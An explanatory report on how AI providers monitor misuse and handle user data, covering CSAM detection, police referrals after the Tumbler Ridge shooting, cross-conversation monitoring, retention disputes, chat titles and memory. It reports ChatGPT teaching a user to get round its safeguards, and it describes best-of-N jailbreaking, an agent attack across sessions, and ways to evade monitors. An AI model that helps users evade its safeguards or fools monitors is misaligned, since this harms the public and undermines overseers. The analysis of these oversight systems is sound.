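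Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 of them showed abuse, the new one would flag about 520 and still find about 100, so reviewers would have about 480 fewer harmless images to look at.

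Reviewers at fal confirmed that 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. Organisations that want the classifier need a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST makes free software for both.

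OpenAI also published a model card, a document that describes how a model works and performs. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) call this a rare move in a field where companies have disclosed very little, but they also point out a serious weakness. The main signal detected about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Other developers do not publish such cards, so outsiders cannot tell whether their classifiers do better.

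When someone tries to find abuse material through ChatGPT, new warnings explain the consequences and direct the user to help. OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the person's access for 24 hours, though specialist support remains available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities. Specialists from two child protection charities and two universities advised on the approach.

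The first of the police tools helps child-safety investigators go through long chat logs, including records that companies handed over under legal orders. It identifies possible connections and builds timelines, with links to the source material.

### Threats to other people

The provider has more discretion over threats of violence. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) explained that the company sent conversations in which users appeared to be planning to harm others to a small review team. If the reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI might refer the case to the police.

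The statement, one paragraph in a long post about mental health, angered many users. Al-Sibai covered their reaction for the news site Futurism in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. By then, OpenAI's staff had considered and rejected a referral in a case that became public six months later.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed two relatives at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. She also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

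OpenAI's systems for detecting misuse had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Fortune (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that her chats described gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. They decided her activity did not meet the criteria for an imminent threat. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

The company has confirmed that it investigated the account over possible violent intentions, banned it and considered referring it to the police, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). The number of employees involved and the subject of the chats come from the Journal's reporting.

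After the attack, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the force investigating the killings. The RCMP acknowledged this in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). The public learned of the earlier flag on 20 February, ten days after the shooting.

The following week, Canadian ministers met OpenAI representatives in Ottawa and called the meeting disappointing. *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals* reports that the company then wrote to the government that it would have referred the account to the police under its current rules. The company also disclosed that the shooter had used another account.

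In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for the company's failure to alert the police. The premier of British Columbia, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as DW reported.

In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to give the government the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). She also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

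That month, a journalist at the magazine Mother Jones published some of the conversations. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that they showed ChatGPT teaching the shooter how to get around its safeguards. Without the full history, outsiders still cannot judge how clear the warning signs were when OpenAI's staff discussed them in June 2025.

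### The new rules on calling the police

In 2025, OpenAI said it "may" refer an imminent threat to the police. By April 2026, it said it notifies them when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It had also started describing its criteria as flexible, because someone planning an attack may never tell ChatGPT the target, the weapon and the time.

The second change is probably more important. A reviewer who waits for a target and a date will miss people who don't disclose them, but without those details it is harder to tell a plan from a fantasy, a short story or an outburst. The company will therefore miss fewer threats but make more mistaken reports.

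### Suicide and self-harm

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for the privacy of users, whose conversations with ChatGPT it called "uniquely private". Its April 2026 account of notifying the police covers only harm to others. ChatGPT instead gives people the number of a crisis line, encourages them to talk to someone they trust and, in the most serious cases, tells them to seek emergency help.

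OpenAI has since added ways to alert someone the user knows. Parents can link their account to their teenager's. If software and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parents by email, text message or phone notification. Parents cannot read the conversations, and the alert contains only what they need to keep the teenager safe.

OpenAI announced in April 2026 that adult users would soon be able to name a trusted contact, who would receive an alert if the user might need support. By mid-May, it listed connecting people with someone they trust among its responses to distress. Because the user chooses the contact in advance, the alert should not go to an abusive partner or an employer unless the user picked that person.

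### The dispute over when to report

The Tumbler Ridge case is the main evidence for reporting users to police earlier. Eight months before the killings, OpenAI's software found the account and its employees debated the risk. Edelson, a law firm seeking victims' families as clients, argues in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that the company's failure was its decision not to report the account. OpenAI has partly conceded this by saying it would refer the same account to police today. Police may also have information that a chatbot company lacks, such as earlier calls to an address or whether someone owns a gun.

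The case is weaker evidence that a report would have prevented the shooting. Officers would have received an account of violent chats in June 2025 and would have needed grounds to act on it, then or in the following months. People who study the case also already know how it ended. OpenAI's reviewers see chats describing gun violence from novelists, gamers and angry people too, and hardly any of them will shoot anyone. Even careful reviewers who report every worrying case will therefore mostly report people who were never going to attack.

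A mistaken report can do serious harm. Many of the readers Al-Sibai quotes objected to sending armed officers, often with little training in calming people down, to someone in a mental health crisis. Earlier in 2025, police had killed a man whose delusions were linked to his use of a chatbot. Critics also asked how OpenAI would find a user's location for emergency responders and warned of swatting, in which someone fakes a threat to send armed police to another person's home. Human review can catch a classifier's mistakes, but it offers less protection against swatting because a reviewer who reads a convincing threat cannot see who typed it.

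Opponents of wider reporting also worry that people will stop confiding in chatbots. OpenAI's privacy argument for not referring self-harm cases to the police rests on a similar concern. The company estimates that more than a million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If some of them stopped mentioning it for fear of a police visit, ChatGPT couldn't direct them to a crisis line. There is little evidence so far that this happens. People were angry during the 2025 backlash, but that doesn't show they changed what they typed.

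Supporters of earlier reporting to police can argue that OpenAI could report threats to others while keeping self-harm cases private. This works when a conversation contains only one kind of danger, but a reviewer may see both in the same chat. The Tumbler Ridge shooter, for example, killed eight other people and herself. When both dangers are present, a suicidal user's privacy depends on how readily the reviewer sees a threat to someone else.

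The public figures do not show how often OpenAI makes these reports. Its transparency page counts government requests, but not the cases OpenAI refers to the police on its own initiative. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026. In the six months before that, it received ten and disclosed data in response to one. To measure false reports, researchers would need the number of referrals and what the police found in those cases.

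## Detecting misuse across many conversations, and the dispute over storing business data

A click farm makes money by faking clicks on online advertisements. If its owner asks Claude to click a button on a web page, the request looks the same as one from a programmer testing a website. A safety classifier that scores each request separately flags none of them. The fraud becomes visible only when a person or program looks at several hundred requests together.

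To detect misuse across many conversations, a provider has to keep something from each one. Many business customers have contracts that require the provider to keep nothing, and in 2026 the two requirements came into conflict.

### Patterns that one conversation cannot reveal

Some attacks can be detected by their repetition. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Other attacks are split across conversations. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A security engineer might ask any of these questions, but together they may indicate a planned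 break-in.

Stolen logins cause a similar problem. A thief who uses an employee's account may not ask for anything forbidden, so the provider has to notice that the account is being used differently.

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can also spread an attack over many sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and keys from one session to the next. An agent can also do damage its user never requested, such as by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

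### Hierarchical summarisation

In October 2024, Anthropic launched computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The company expected people to use it for spam and fraud, and for other kinds of misuse it could not predict. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, published in February 2025 by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how the company monitors for such misuse.

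The system first summarises each interaction (one prompt and the model's response). The original may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, which a language model reduces to a few hundred tokens in a fixed structure. The summary covers what the user wanted, any real-world effects, and details such as the languages used.

Software then collects the summaries, usually for a single user, and a language model writes a report on them. The report breaks down the user's activity by type, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.

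Summarizing each request first lets the model compare them all. Suppose the owner of the click farm has sent 400 requests of 100,000 tokens each. That is 40 million tokens, far more than the model can process at once. At 300 tokens each, the 400 summaries total 120,000 tokens, which the model can process together.

The report also includes a harm tier, which Anthropic uses to choose which reports people should review. Anthropic's instructions define the tiers, give examples of harmful behaviour for each, and tell the model to flag plainly harmful activity that the examples don't cover. The model flagged users' attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, for instance, which Anthropic had not listed.

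A member of Anthropic's Safeguards team reads the report. If the reviewer agrees that it suggests a violation, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's other prompts, which helps show whether the cited ones are typical. If the original text confirms the violation, Anthropic can warn or ban the user.

Apart from people testing the system, the most harmful activity Anthropic had found by February 2025 was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

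Summaries save reviewers time, but they don't make a conversation anonymous. For example, "The user wants a letter to a landlord who has kept the deposit" reveals a private dispute. Anthropic therefore applies the same access controls to summaries as to the original text. Only the Safeguards team uses this system, which examines individual users. Anthropic has a separate tool, Clio, for studying general patterns across many users.

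### How well the summaries work

Members of the Safeguards team compared summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with the original interactions. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge harm. A summary rated "Mostly" or "Yes" on a four-point scale passed, so it could contain minor errors or leave out minor details.

The researchers chose a varied sample that included both real use and Anthropic's own attempts to misuse the model, so the percentages do not measure how often summaries of everyday traffic are wrong. The raters also worked for the company that built the system.

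Inaccurate summaries matter less when the misuse spans many conversations. If 4% of the click farm's 400 summaries are inaccurate, 384 good ones remain, and the report will probably still describe a click farm. An attack split between two conversations is easier to miss, because a mistake in either summary could hide the connection. At the same error rate, if errors occur independently, both summaries will be accurate enough only about 92% of the time.

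Anthropic has published less about the accuracy of the usage reports. Sumers and colleagues call them highly reliable in practice but harder to assess, because their conclusions are more abstract. The team compared the harm tiers with reviewers' decisions, measuring precision (the share of flags that were correct) and recall (the share of harmful cases the system caught), but did not publish the results.

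Recall is particularly hard to measure with this procedure. Reviewers read the report first and opened the original text only if they agreed that the report looked worrying, so they would have had no reason to check a report that wrongly made a user look harmless. Users could also try to write text that deceives the summarising model, which is why Anthropic keeps the model's exact instructions secret.

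### What zero data retention covers

Under zero data retention (ZDR), software can still check a prompt and its answer for harm before the provider discards both. Banks, hospitals and law firms value ZDR because a provider cannot leak, search or hand over text it no longer has.

Zero data retention (ZDR) does not always mean that nothing is stored. Under some of its ZDR contracts, Anthropic can still store text when needed to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI warns in its developer documentation that some features may still store data even when a customer has ZDR. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing business, offers other companies' models through its Bedrock service. AWS defines ZDR there as keeping requests and responses out of durable storage and not sharing them with the model's provider.

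Hierarchical summarisation cannot work under strict zero data retention (ZDR). By the time a click farm sends its four-hundredth request, the provider has discarded the first 399. Keeping only the summaries would still conflict with ZDR, since they contain the substance of the conversations.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring businesses to accept 30 days of data storage to use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two models share an underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards and is generally available, while Mythos is open only to approved partners. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that the company extended the rule to versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both models on 31 August and 9 November. Older models kept their existing terms.

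The rule changed nothing for businesses that already let Anthropic store their data. A company with ZDR had to turn on storage in the part of its account where it wanted to use Fable, but could keep ZDR for older models elsewhere in the account.

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can gain access in controlled circumstances, such as when an automated system flags a conversation. Every access is recorded in a log the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it longer.

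Anthropic promises on its list of covered models to keep data for "at least" 30 days, whereas AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* gives 30 days as the maximum.

To use Fable 5, Bedrock customers initially also had to choose a setting that allowed AWS to keep their data and share it with model providers. InfoQ (2026) reports that three days after the launch, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models, citing a US export control directive. AWS later announced Fable 5's return to Bedrock in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. AWS now stores the data itself and does not share it with Anthropic, and AWS staff carry out any human review.

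### Why customers objected

Many customers accepted the security argument but had trouble accepting the storage. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists some of their difficulties. A business that lets another company hold its data may have to notify all its clients and change their contracts. It may also have to follow strict rules on who can read certain documents, such as privileged legal material or drug safety reports. Those rules might bar an Anthropic reviewer from reading a flagged conversation.

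Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models. The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, allows companies to store personal data if they have a lawful reason and meet its other conditions, so Willing's claim that storing proprietary data violates the law is too sweeping. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* more cautiously describes the storage as awkward to approve under the GDPR and the rules for health and financial records.

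In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic said the policy could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

### Two designs that keep text away from the provider's staff

OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which looks for patterns across related interactions without letting OpenAI's employees read them. According to The Next Web, The Wall Street Journal described the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's dissatisfied customers, and Bloomberg named Microsoft among the early testers.

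Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. It had developed EFS with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest US banks. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with ZDR for internal business applications.

EFS changes where data is stored, but customers who use it still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, as The Stack points out. For everyone else, 30-day storage remained the default. Willing's headline therefore overstates the change by suggesting that Anthropic dropped the storage requirement.

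The table compares the standard rule with the two newer designs, based on the companies' descriptions and AWS's rules for Bedrock:

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text? | Anthropic or a cloud company | The customer, in its own cloud account, if it chooses this option | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form |
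| Who holds the encryption keys? | The company storing the text, though eligible customers can use their own | The customer, if it chooses this option | The customer |
| What can the provider's staff see? | Flagged conversations, through controlled access | No prompts or answers | The type and severity of the suspected misuse, but no prompts or answers |
| Who reviews a flag? | Approved reviewers at Anthropic, or AWS staff on Bedrock | The customer's staff | The customer's staff investigate, and OpenAI decides whether to act on the account |
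| What are the main exceptions? | Longer storage for flagged text or legal reasons | On Bedrock, AWS may store and review suspected child abuse material | OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child abuse material for human review |

With EFS, the monitoring software checks a rolling window of the customer's traffic for signs of stolen logins and for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. Pogorelec reports that the case contains no prompts or answers, so the team has to look up the conversations in its own records. On Bedrock and Google's cloud service, the cloud company runs the monitoring, and the data stays within its systems.

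OpenAI's design gives the provider a larger role after an alert. The customer receives the full alert, but OpenAI also receives a limited signal and can use it to restrict or close the account. A customer that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can choose to share the relevant text in an appeal.

### How far the two systems have come

EFS entered public beta in late November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, 24 November). Eligible customers can use it directly through Anthropic or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and support for Microsoft Foundry is planned. According to AWS's documentation, temporary ZDR for eligible Bedrock customers ends on 31 December 2026, after which AWS will store their Fable traffic for up to 30 days. Customers who want the text in their own storage therefore have only a few weeks to set it up.

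OpenAI planned to begin its wider rollout in September. Its developer documentation now lists ZDR with PSP as an option for customers who set up their own storage and meet other technical requirements. This shows that PSP has moved beyond the August preview, but not how many customers use it. OpenAI also promised a technical white paper in September but does not appear to have published one by early December.

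Even with PSP, some routes to OpenAI's models still involve data storage. By default, AWS keeps flagged traffic to most OpenAI models on Bedrock for up to 30 days, although eligible customers can ask for full ZDR. For Fable, AWS keeps all traffic by default, whether or not a classifier has flagged it.

### Does detection require storage?

Both companies' designs support the claim that software cannot find a pattern over time unless it retains some information. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, makes the same point in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), and sees the dispute as being about how much original text the provider needs in addition to the signals. PSP, which OpenAI presents as a way to preserve ZDR, also relies on stored content.

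Anthropic's case for holding the text itself is much weaker. Within weeks of calling its 30-day policy essential, the company announced a system in which customers could hold the data instead. Anthropic may still need to process the text, but it evidently does not need to own the storage or let its employees read it.

How much text a company needs to keep also depends on the attack. An account that sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden request may produce many high classification scores. Software could detect that pattern from the scores alone, and Anthropic already keeps classifier results under ZDR. Scores would be little help with the click farm, because its individual requests look harmless. Summaries could reveal the fraud, but a reviewer would need the original interactions to check them.

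Neither company reports in its announcement how many attacks this monitoring has caught that single-request checks would have missed. The operation against 50 organisations is good evidence that attackers work across sessions, but it cannot show how much 30 days of storage helps. In its September announcement, Anthropic says only that it must store data for "a meaningful period of time". If data is kept for 30 days, an attacker could wait five weeks between steps, so that the record of one step is deleted before the next.

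Moving the data to customers may also make some attacks harder to find. If someone uses accounts at two companies, each company stores only part of the activity. Anthropic says EFS can connect activity across accounts, but does not specify in its announcement whether those accounts can belong to different customers. The provider could combine limited signals from both companies without combining the text, but it would then have less evidence.

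The customer itself might also be responsible for the misuse. Alerting a bank's security team makes sense if an employee has lost a password, because the bank will want to know. But if a criminal group has set up a company to gain access to the model, the alert would warn the group that its misuse had been detected. Anthropic partly addresses this by limiting EFS to eligible organisations, and its live classifiers still check every request. PSP is better suited to this case because OpenAI also receives a signal and can act without the customer's cooperation.

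### How private is a limited signal?

A limited signal is far more private than a stored conversation that an employee may open. If PSP used ten categories of misuse and three levels of severity, for example, a flag would give OpenAI's staff one of 30 possible labels, while the conversation itself might contain a company's source code or a patient's medical history.

The label can still be sensitive. A report of suspected biological weapons research at a named drug company could damage the company's reputation even if the flag is false. Several flags over a month might also suggest to OpenAI's staff what a customer is working on, though they would learn much less than they would from reading the conversations.

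OpenAI's software has to decrypt the text before looking for patterns, so encryption does not hide the text from the software. OpenAI says its employees have no copy of the keys, which would protect customers from an employee who opens the storage directly. Customers also need assurance that the monitoring software sends out only the limited signal and keeps no readable copy of the text.

Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* discusses ways to provide such assurance. Tetali leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, which builds infrastructure for protecting private data. One approach is confidential computing, which processes data in a protected part of a computer that the machine's operator cannot inspect. Another is remote attestation, which uses cryptography to show an outsider what software is running there. OpenAI's August announcement mentions neither, so it does not show whether PSP uses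 them.

Even with these protections, a customer who has checked one version of the software still has to trust the next update. Tetali lists updates, appeals and security incidents among the unsolved problems. Gogia considers the overall architecture feasible but thinks verification is the hard part. A white paper could explain the design, but customers would also need independent tests or technical proof that the running system matched it.

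The limited signal also makes false flags harder to correct, because OpenAI's staff cannot open the conversation to check. They can act on the signal or ask the customer for an explanation. A customer that wants to appeal may have to choose between revealing confidential text and accepting a decision it thinks is wrong. OpenAI's staff do review images flagged as possible child abuse, whether or not the customer wants to reveal them.

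Under EFS, the customer sorts true flags from false ones. A large bank already has a security team that does similar work, but for other companies this is a new expense. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes the alert queue as "now yours to staff". Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers who choose to store the data themselves pay their cloud provider for the storage.

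Both systems protect a business's information from its AI provider, but they do much less to protect employees' privacy from their employer. With customer-controlled storage, the employer holds the conversations and receives alerts about suspicious activity, so colleagues may be able to find and read an employee's chats more easily.

### Personal accounts

None of these protections covers consumer accounts. OpenAI offers ZDR and PSP to eligible business and API customers, but not to ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus or Pro users. Anthropic's temporary ZDR and EFS are likewise for eligible organisations, not for individuals with Claude Free, Pro, Max or Ultra.

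Anthropic says the 30-day rule did not affect its consumer plans because it already stored conversations on those plans. The campaign by banks and other large customers therefore did not benefit people who use Claude from personal accounts.

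## Chat titles and memory summaries

Anthropic writes its monitoring summaries for its own reviewers, but chatbots also summarise conversations for their users. Each chat gets a title of a few words, which appears in the list of past chats. For many users, the chatbot also keeps a memory, which is a set of notes from past chats.

Providers store chat titles and memory summaries in addition to the transcript. If a tenant asks for help with a letter, the provider may store the chat, the title "Deposit Dispute Letter" and a note that the user is in a dispute with their landlord.

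### How a chat gets its title

Software usually generates a chat's title by sending a language model a separate request with part of the conversation and an instruction to name it. Open WebUI's *Task Models* describes this process for a chat interface that organisations can install themselves and connect to different companies' models.

An older version of Open WebUI's documentation includes the full default prompt for chat titles. It first tells the model to write a "concise, 3-5 word title with an emoji" that reflects the main theme, uses the chat's main language and puts accuracy ahead of creativity. It then gives a few examples, such as "Remote Work Productivity Tips", followed by the last two messages of the chat. After the first exchange, those are the user's question and the chatbot's answer. The model has to return the title in a fixed format, such as { "title": "Deposit Dispute Letter"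 }, so that the software can extract it and save it with the chat.

Other programs differ in when they generate titles and how much text they send. Hasura's tool for asking questions about data uses a shortened copy of the user's first message as the title until the first exchange is over (Hasura, *Chat Titles*). LibreChat, another open-source chat interface, added a setting in June 2025 that by default put both the user's message and the reply into the title prompt (LibreChat, 2025). A later version starts on the title as soon as the user sends the first message and uses only that message, so the chat can have a title before the chatbot has finished answering.

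A small model is enough for writing chat titles. Open WebUI uses the chat's own model unless an administrator changes the setting, but recommends a small, fast one, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano or Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. A reasoning model might take several seconds to produce a three-word title, and the organisation would pay for all of that reasoning. LibreChat's *Shared Endpoint Settings* also gives an example that uses a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to title chats with Anthropic's models.

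The choice of title model can affect who receives the text. If an organisation uses Anthropic's Claude for its chats and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano for titles, OpenAI also receives part of each new conversation. Open WebUI's title requests bypass any filters the organisation has added to log or redact messages. A law firm that removes clients' names before messages reach the chatbot could still send those names to the title model.

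ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are closed products, so users see the finished title but not the request that produced it. The companies probably use a similar method, because it costs little to run and works with any chatbot. Outsiders can only guess which model they use, how they word the prompt and how much of the chat they send.

A chat's title shows only that software processed the text, though an accurate title can give the impression that somebody read the chat. An employee or contractor may also read the conversation, for instance after a safety flag, but the title is not evidence of that.

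### When titles go wrong

In a discussion on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models that also ran the chatbot HuggingChat, a user complained that a chat beginning "How are you?" had the title "Doing well thank you!" The model that generated titles had answered the message instead of summarising it. A HuggingChat team member replied that the prompt already included an instruction not to answer, but that the team used a small model, which sometimes "hallucinates".

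Some failures in title generation expose more of the conversation than a good title would. If the title model's reply is not in the expected format, Open WebUI names the chat after the whole first message, so "I could kill my landlord. Help me word this letter" would appear in full in the list of chats. A reasoning model can also reach its 1,000-token limit before it finishes the title, which leaves a fragment.

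These reports explain how titles fail, but not how often.

### Memory in ChatGPT and Claude

Memory works across conversations, so a detail from one chat can affect an answer months later. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describe the two systems as they stood in autumn 2026:

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| What does memory draw on? | Past chats, saved memories and the user's standing instructions; for some users, also files and connected apps such as Gmail | Chats, and tasks in Claude Cowork, which carries out office work such as drafting documents |
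| When does it change? | Continually, in the background | During the chat |
| What can the user see? | A summary that may omit some details | A list of topics, each of which opens as text |
| Can it include health, religion or politics? | Yes, if the user has shared such information | Only if the user turns this on |

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of separate facts. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, explains that ChatGPT added to this list only during a conversation and mostly in response to a clear cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The entries often went out of date. In April 2025, OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that writes and revises the memory using many past chats. The June 2026 version uses dreaming as its main system. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, ChatGPT now keeps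 a prose profile, divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel.

Users can read and correct a summary of this profile, but OpenAI says the summary may leave out details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary". A list of sources may also appear below an answer, showing which chat, file or email ChatGPT drew on, but this list may be incomplete too. A user who finds nothing about their landlord in the summary therefore can't be sure that ChatGPT no longer has a record of the dispute.

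The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a subject up, but it does not delete the original chat, file or email. Another option deletes the remembered information in the summary and turns memory off. If the user later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may draw the same information again from chats still in the history. Even with memory off, OpenAI still makes limited use of past context for safety.

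Before Anthropic changed its system in 2026, Claude summarised a user's chats after they ended and combined the results once a day. A few organisations still have this arrangement. Claude now saves short files on separate topics while the user is chatting. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a project deadline that moves to September. The next conversation already includes the new date, even though the user didn't ask Claude to remember it.

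Memory is on by default for personal Claude accounts. Anthropic says Claude never saves certain information, even on request, including government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status. Claude saves some other subjects, including health and religious beliefs, only with the user's permission. A quarrel with a landlord is on neither list, and Claude's memory can include the people and places in a user's life, so Claude may save a note about a tenant who describes one.

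### When the original chat is gone

Deleting a Claude chat does not delete the memories that came from it, which the user has to find and delete separately. Deleting a ChatGPT chat also leaves its saved memories in place. OpenAI advises users who want to remove a memory fully to delete the memory, the chat where they first shared the information, and any other place it appears. The company may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

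Claude's older system, unlike the new one, removed a deleted chat's contents from the memory summary within 24 hours, according to Anthropic, which still described that system in August 2026 for the customers who had it. The new system suits people who clear out old chats but want Claude to keep what it has learned. It is worse for someone who deletes a chat because they regret what they typed, since the most revealing sentence may remain in a file they have never opened.

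In August, if the owner of an organisation's account turned memory off, everyone's entries were deleted. Under the rules Anthropic published by November, the entries remain, and members cannot view or delete them while memory is off. Owners can't open an individual's memories in the settings either, but exports of conversation history still include them, so an employee may be unable to delete a note that their employer can download. If an organisation limits how long it keeps chats, Claude can delete memory entries that nobody has updated within that time.

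### How long chats are condensed

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a chat approaches this limit, software can have a model summarise the older messages, a process developers call compaction. The chatbot then works from the summary and the most recent messages.

The original messages usually remain in storage. Cloudflare, whose tools developers use to build AI agents, describes compaction as summarising older messages "without losing the underlying data", and its software can search the full history. The user may scroll up and see a message that the model no longer has in its input. If the tenant mentioned early on that the deposit was £1,200 and the summary includes the deposit but not the amount, the chatbot may later ask for the amount or get it wrong.

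Compaction needs a more capable model than writing a title does, since a poor summary affects every later answer. Open WebUI has a separate setting for the compaction model, which defaults to the model the user is chatting with. Docker, which makes tools for software developers, also has separate settings for compaction and titles in its agent software.

### How accurate are memories?

OpenAI tests ChatGPT's memory by asking questions that the chatbot can answer well only if it uses a fact about the user. It also tests whether the chatbot follows preferences, for example by suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian, and whether it accounts for the passage of time. OpenAI reports that the new system recalls relevant facts better than the earlier ones.

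The company also gives an example of the older kind of mistake. A user who has returned from Singapore to California asks for a takeaway that is still open. ChatGPT, using an outdated memory, recommends places in Singapore that serve food at 5:19 in the morning. This error is obvious, and the user can correct it. An incorrect memory about someone's job or finances could affect advice for months without any answer looking strange.

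OpenAI's tests score answers, so they do not directly measure how many statements in a typical user's memory are false. Anthropic's accuracy figures for its monitoring summaries are not a good substitute, because each summary covered only one interaction. Memory combines many conversations, some of them years old, in which the user may have been joking, writing fiction or asking on behalf of a friend.

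### Why a few words can be sensitive

Anyone who glances at the screen can learn about the tenant's dispute from the chat's title, without opening the chat and reading the transcript. The title may also be visible on a locked phone if the app includes titles in notifications.

OpenAI lets users hide chat titles by locking chats, a feature that its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced on 20 October. Locked chats don't appear in the regular history, pinned chats or search results, and users need a PIN or the device's own authentication to open them. Before the launch, Android Authority found text in the app saying that locking would keep a chat's "title and content out of view".

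Locking a chat does not erase what ChatGPT has already remembered from it. OpenAI says new messages in a locked chat do not personalise regular chats, but details from before the lock can still appear in them. In OpenAI's demonstration of improved memory, ChatGPT begins an answer about takeaways by naming the user's neighbourhood. Anyone who saw that answer over the user's shoulder or through a shared link would learn roughly where the user lives.

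ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as a user's location or diet, in web searches, and it can send those searches to outside companies. If a user with a personal account allows training, OpenAI may use both chats and remembered information to improve its models, and people may read them as part of that work.

### The March 2023 leak

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's chats. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Shut Down ChatGPT to Fix Bug Exposing User Chat Titles* (2023) reported that the titles appeared in the sidebar, where users normally see their own.

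OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the fault to redis-py, an open-source library that connected ChatGPT's servers to a cache. The cache temporarily stored user information so the servers didn't have to check the main database for every request.

The servers shared a pool of connections to the cache. If a server requested a tenant's list of chats but cancelled the request before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection. The next request to use that connection, perhaps on behalf of a stranger, received it. This usually caused an error message, but if the leftover data was of the type the server expected, the server accepted it and the stranger saw the tenant's chat titles. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI had made a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests, which made such mix-ups more likely.

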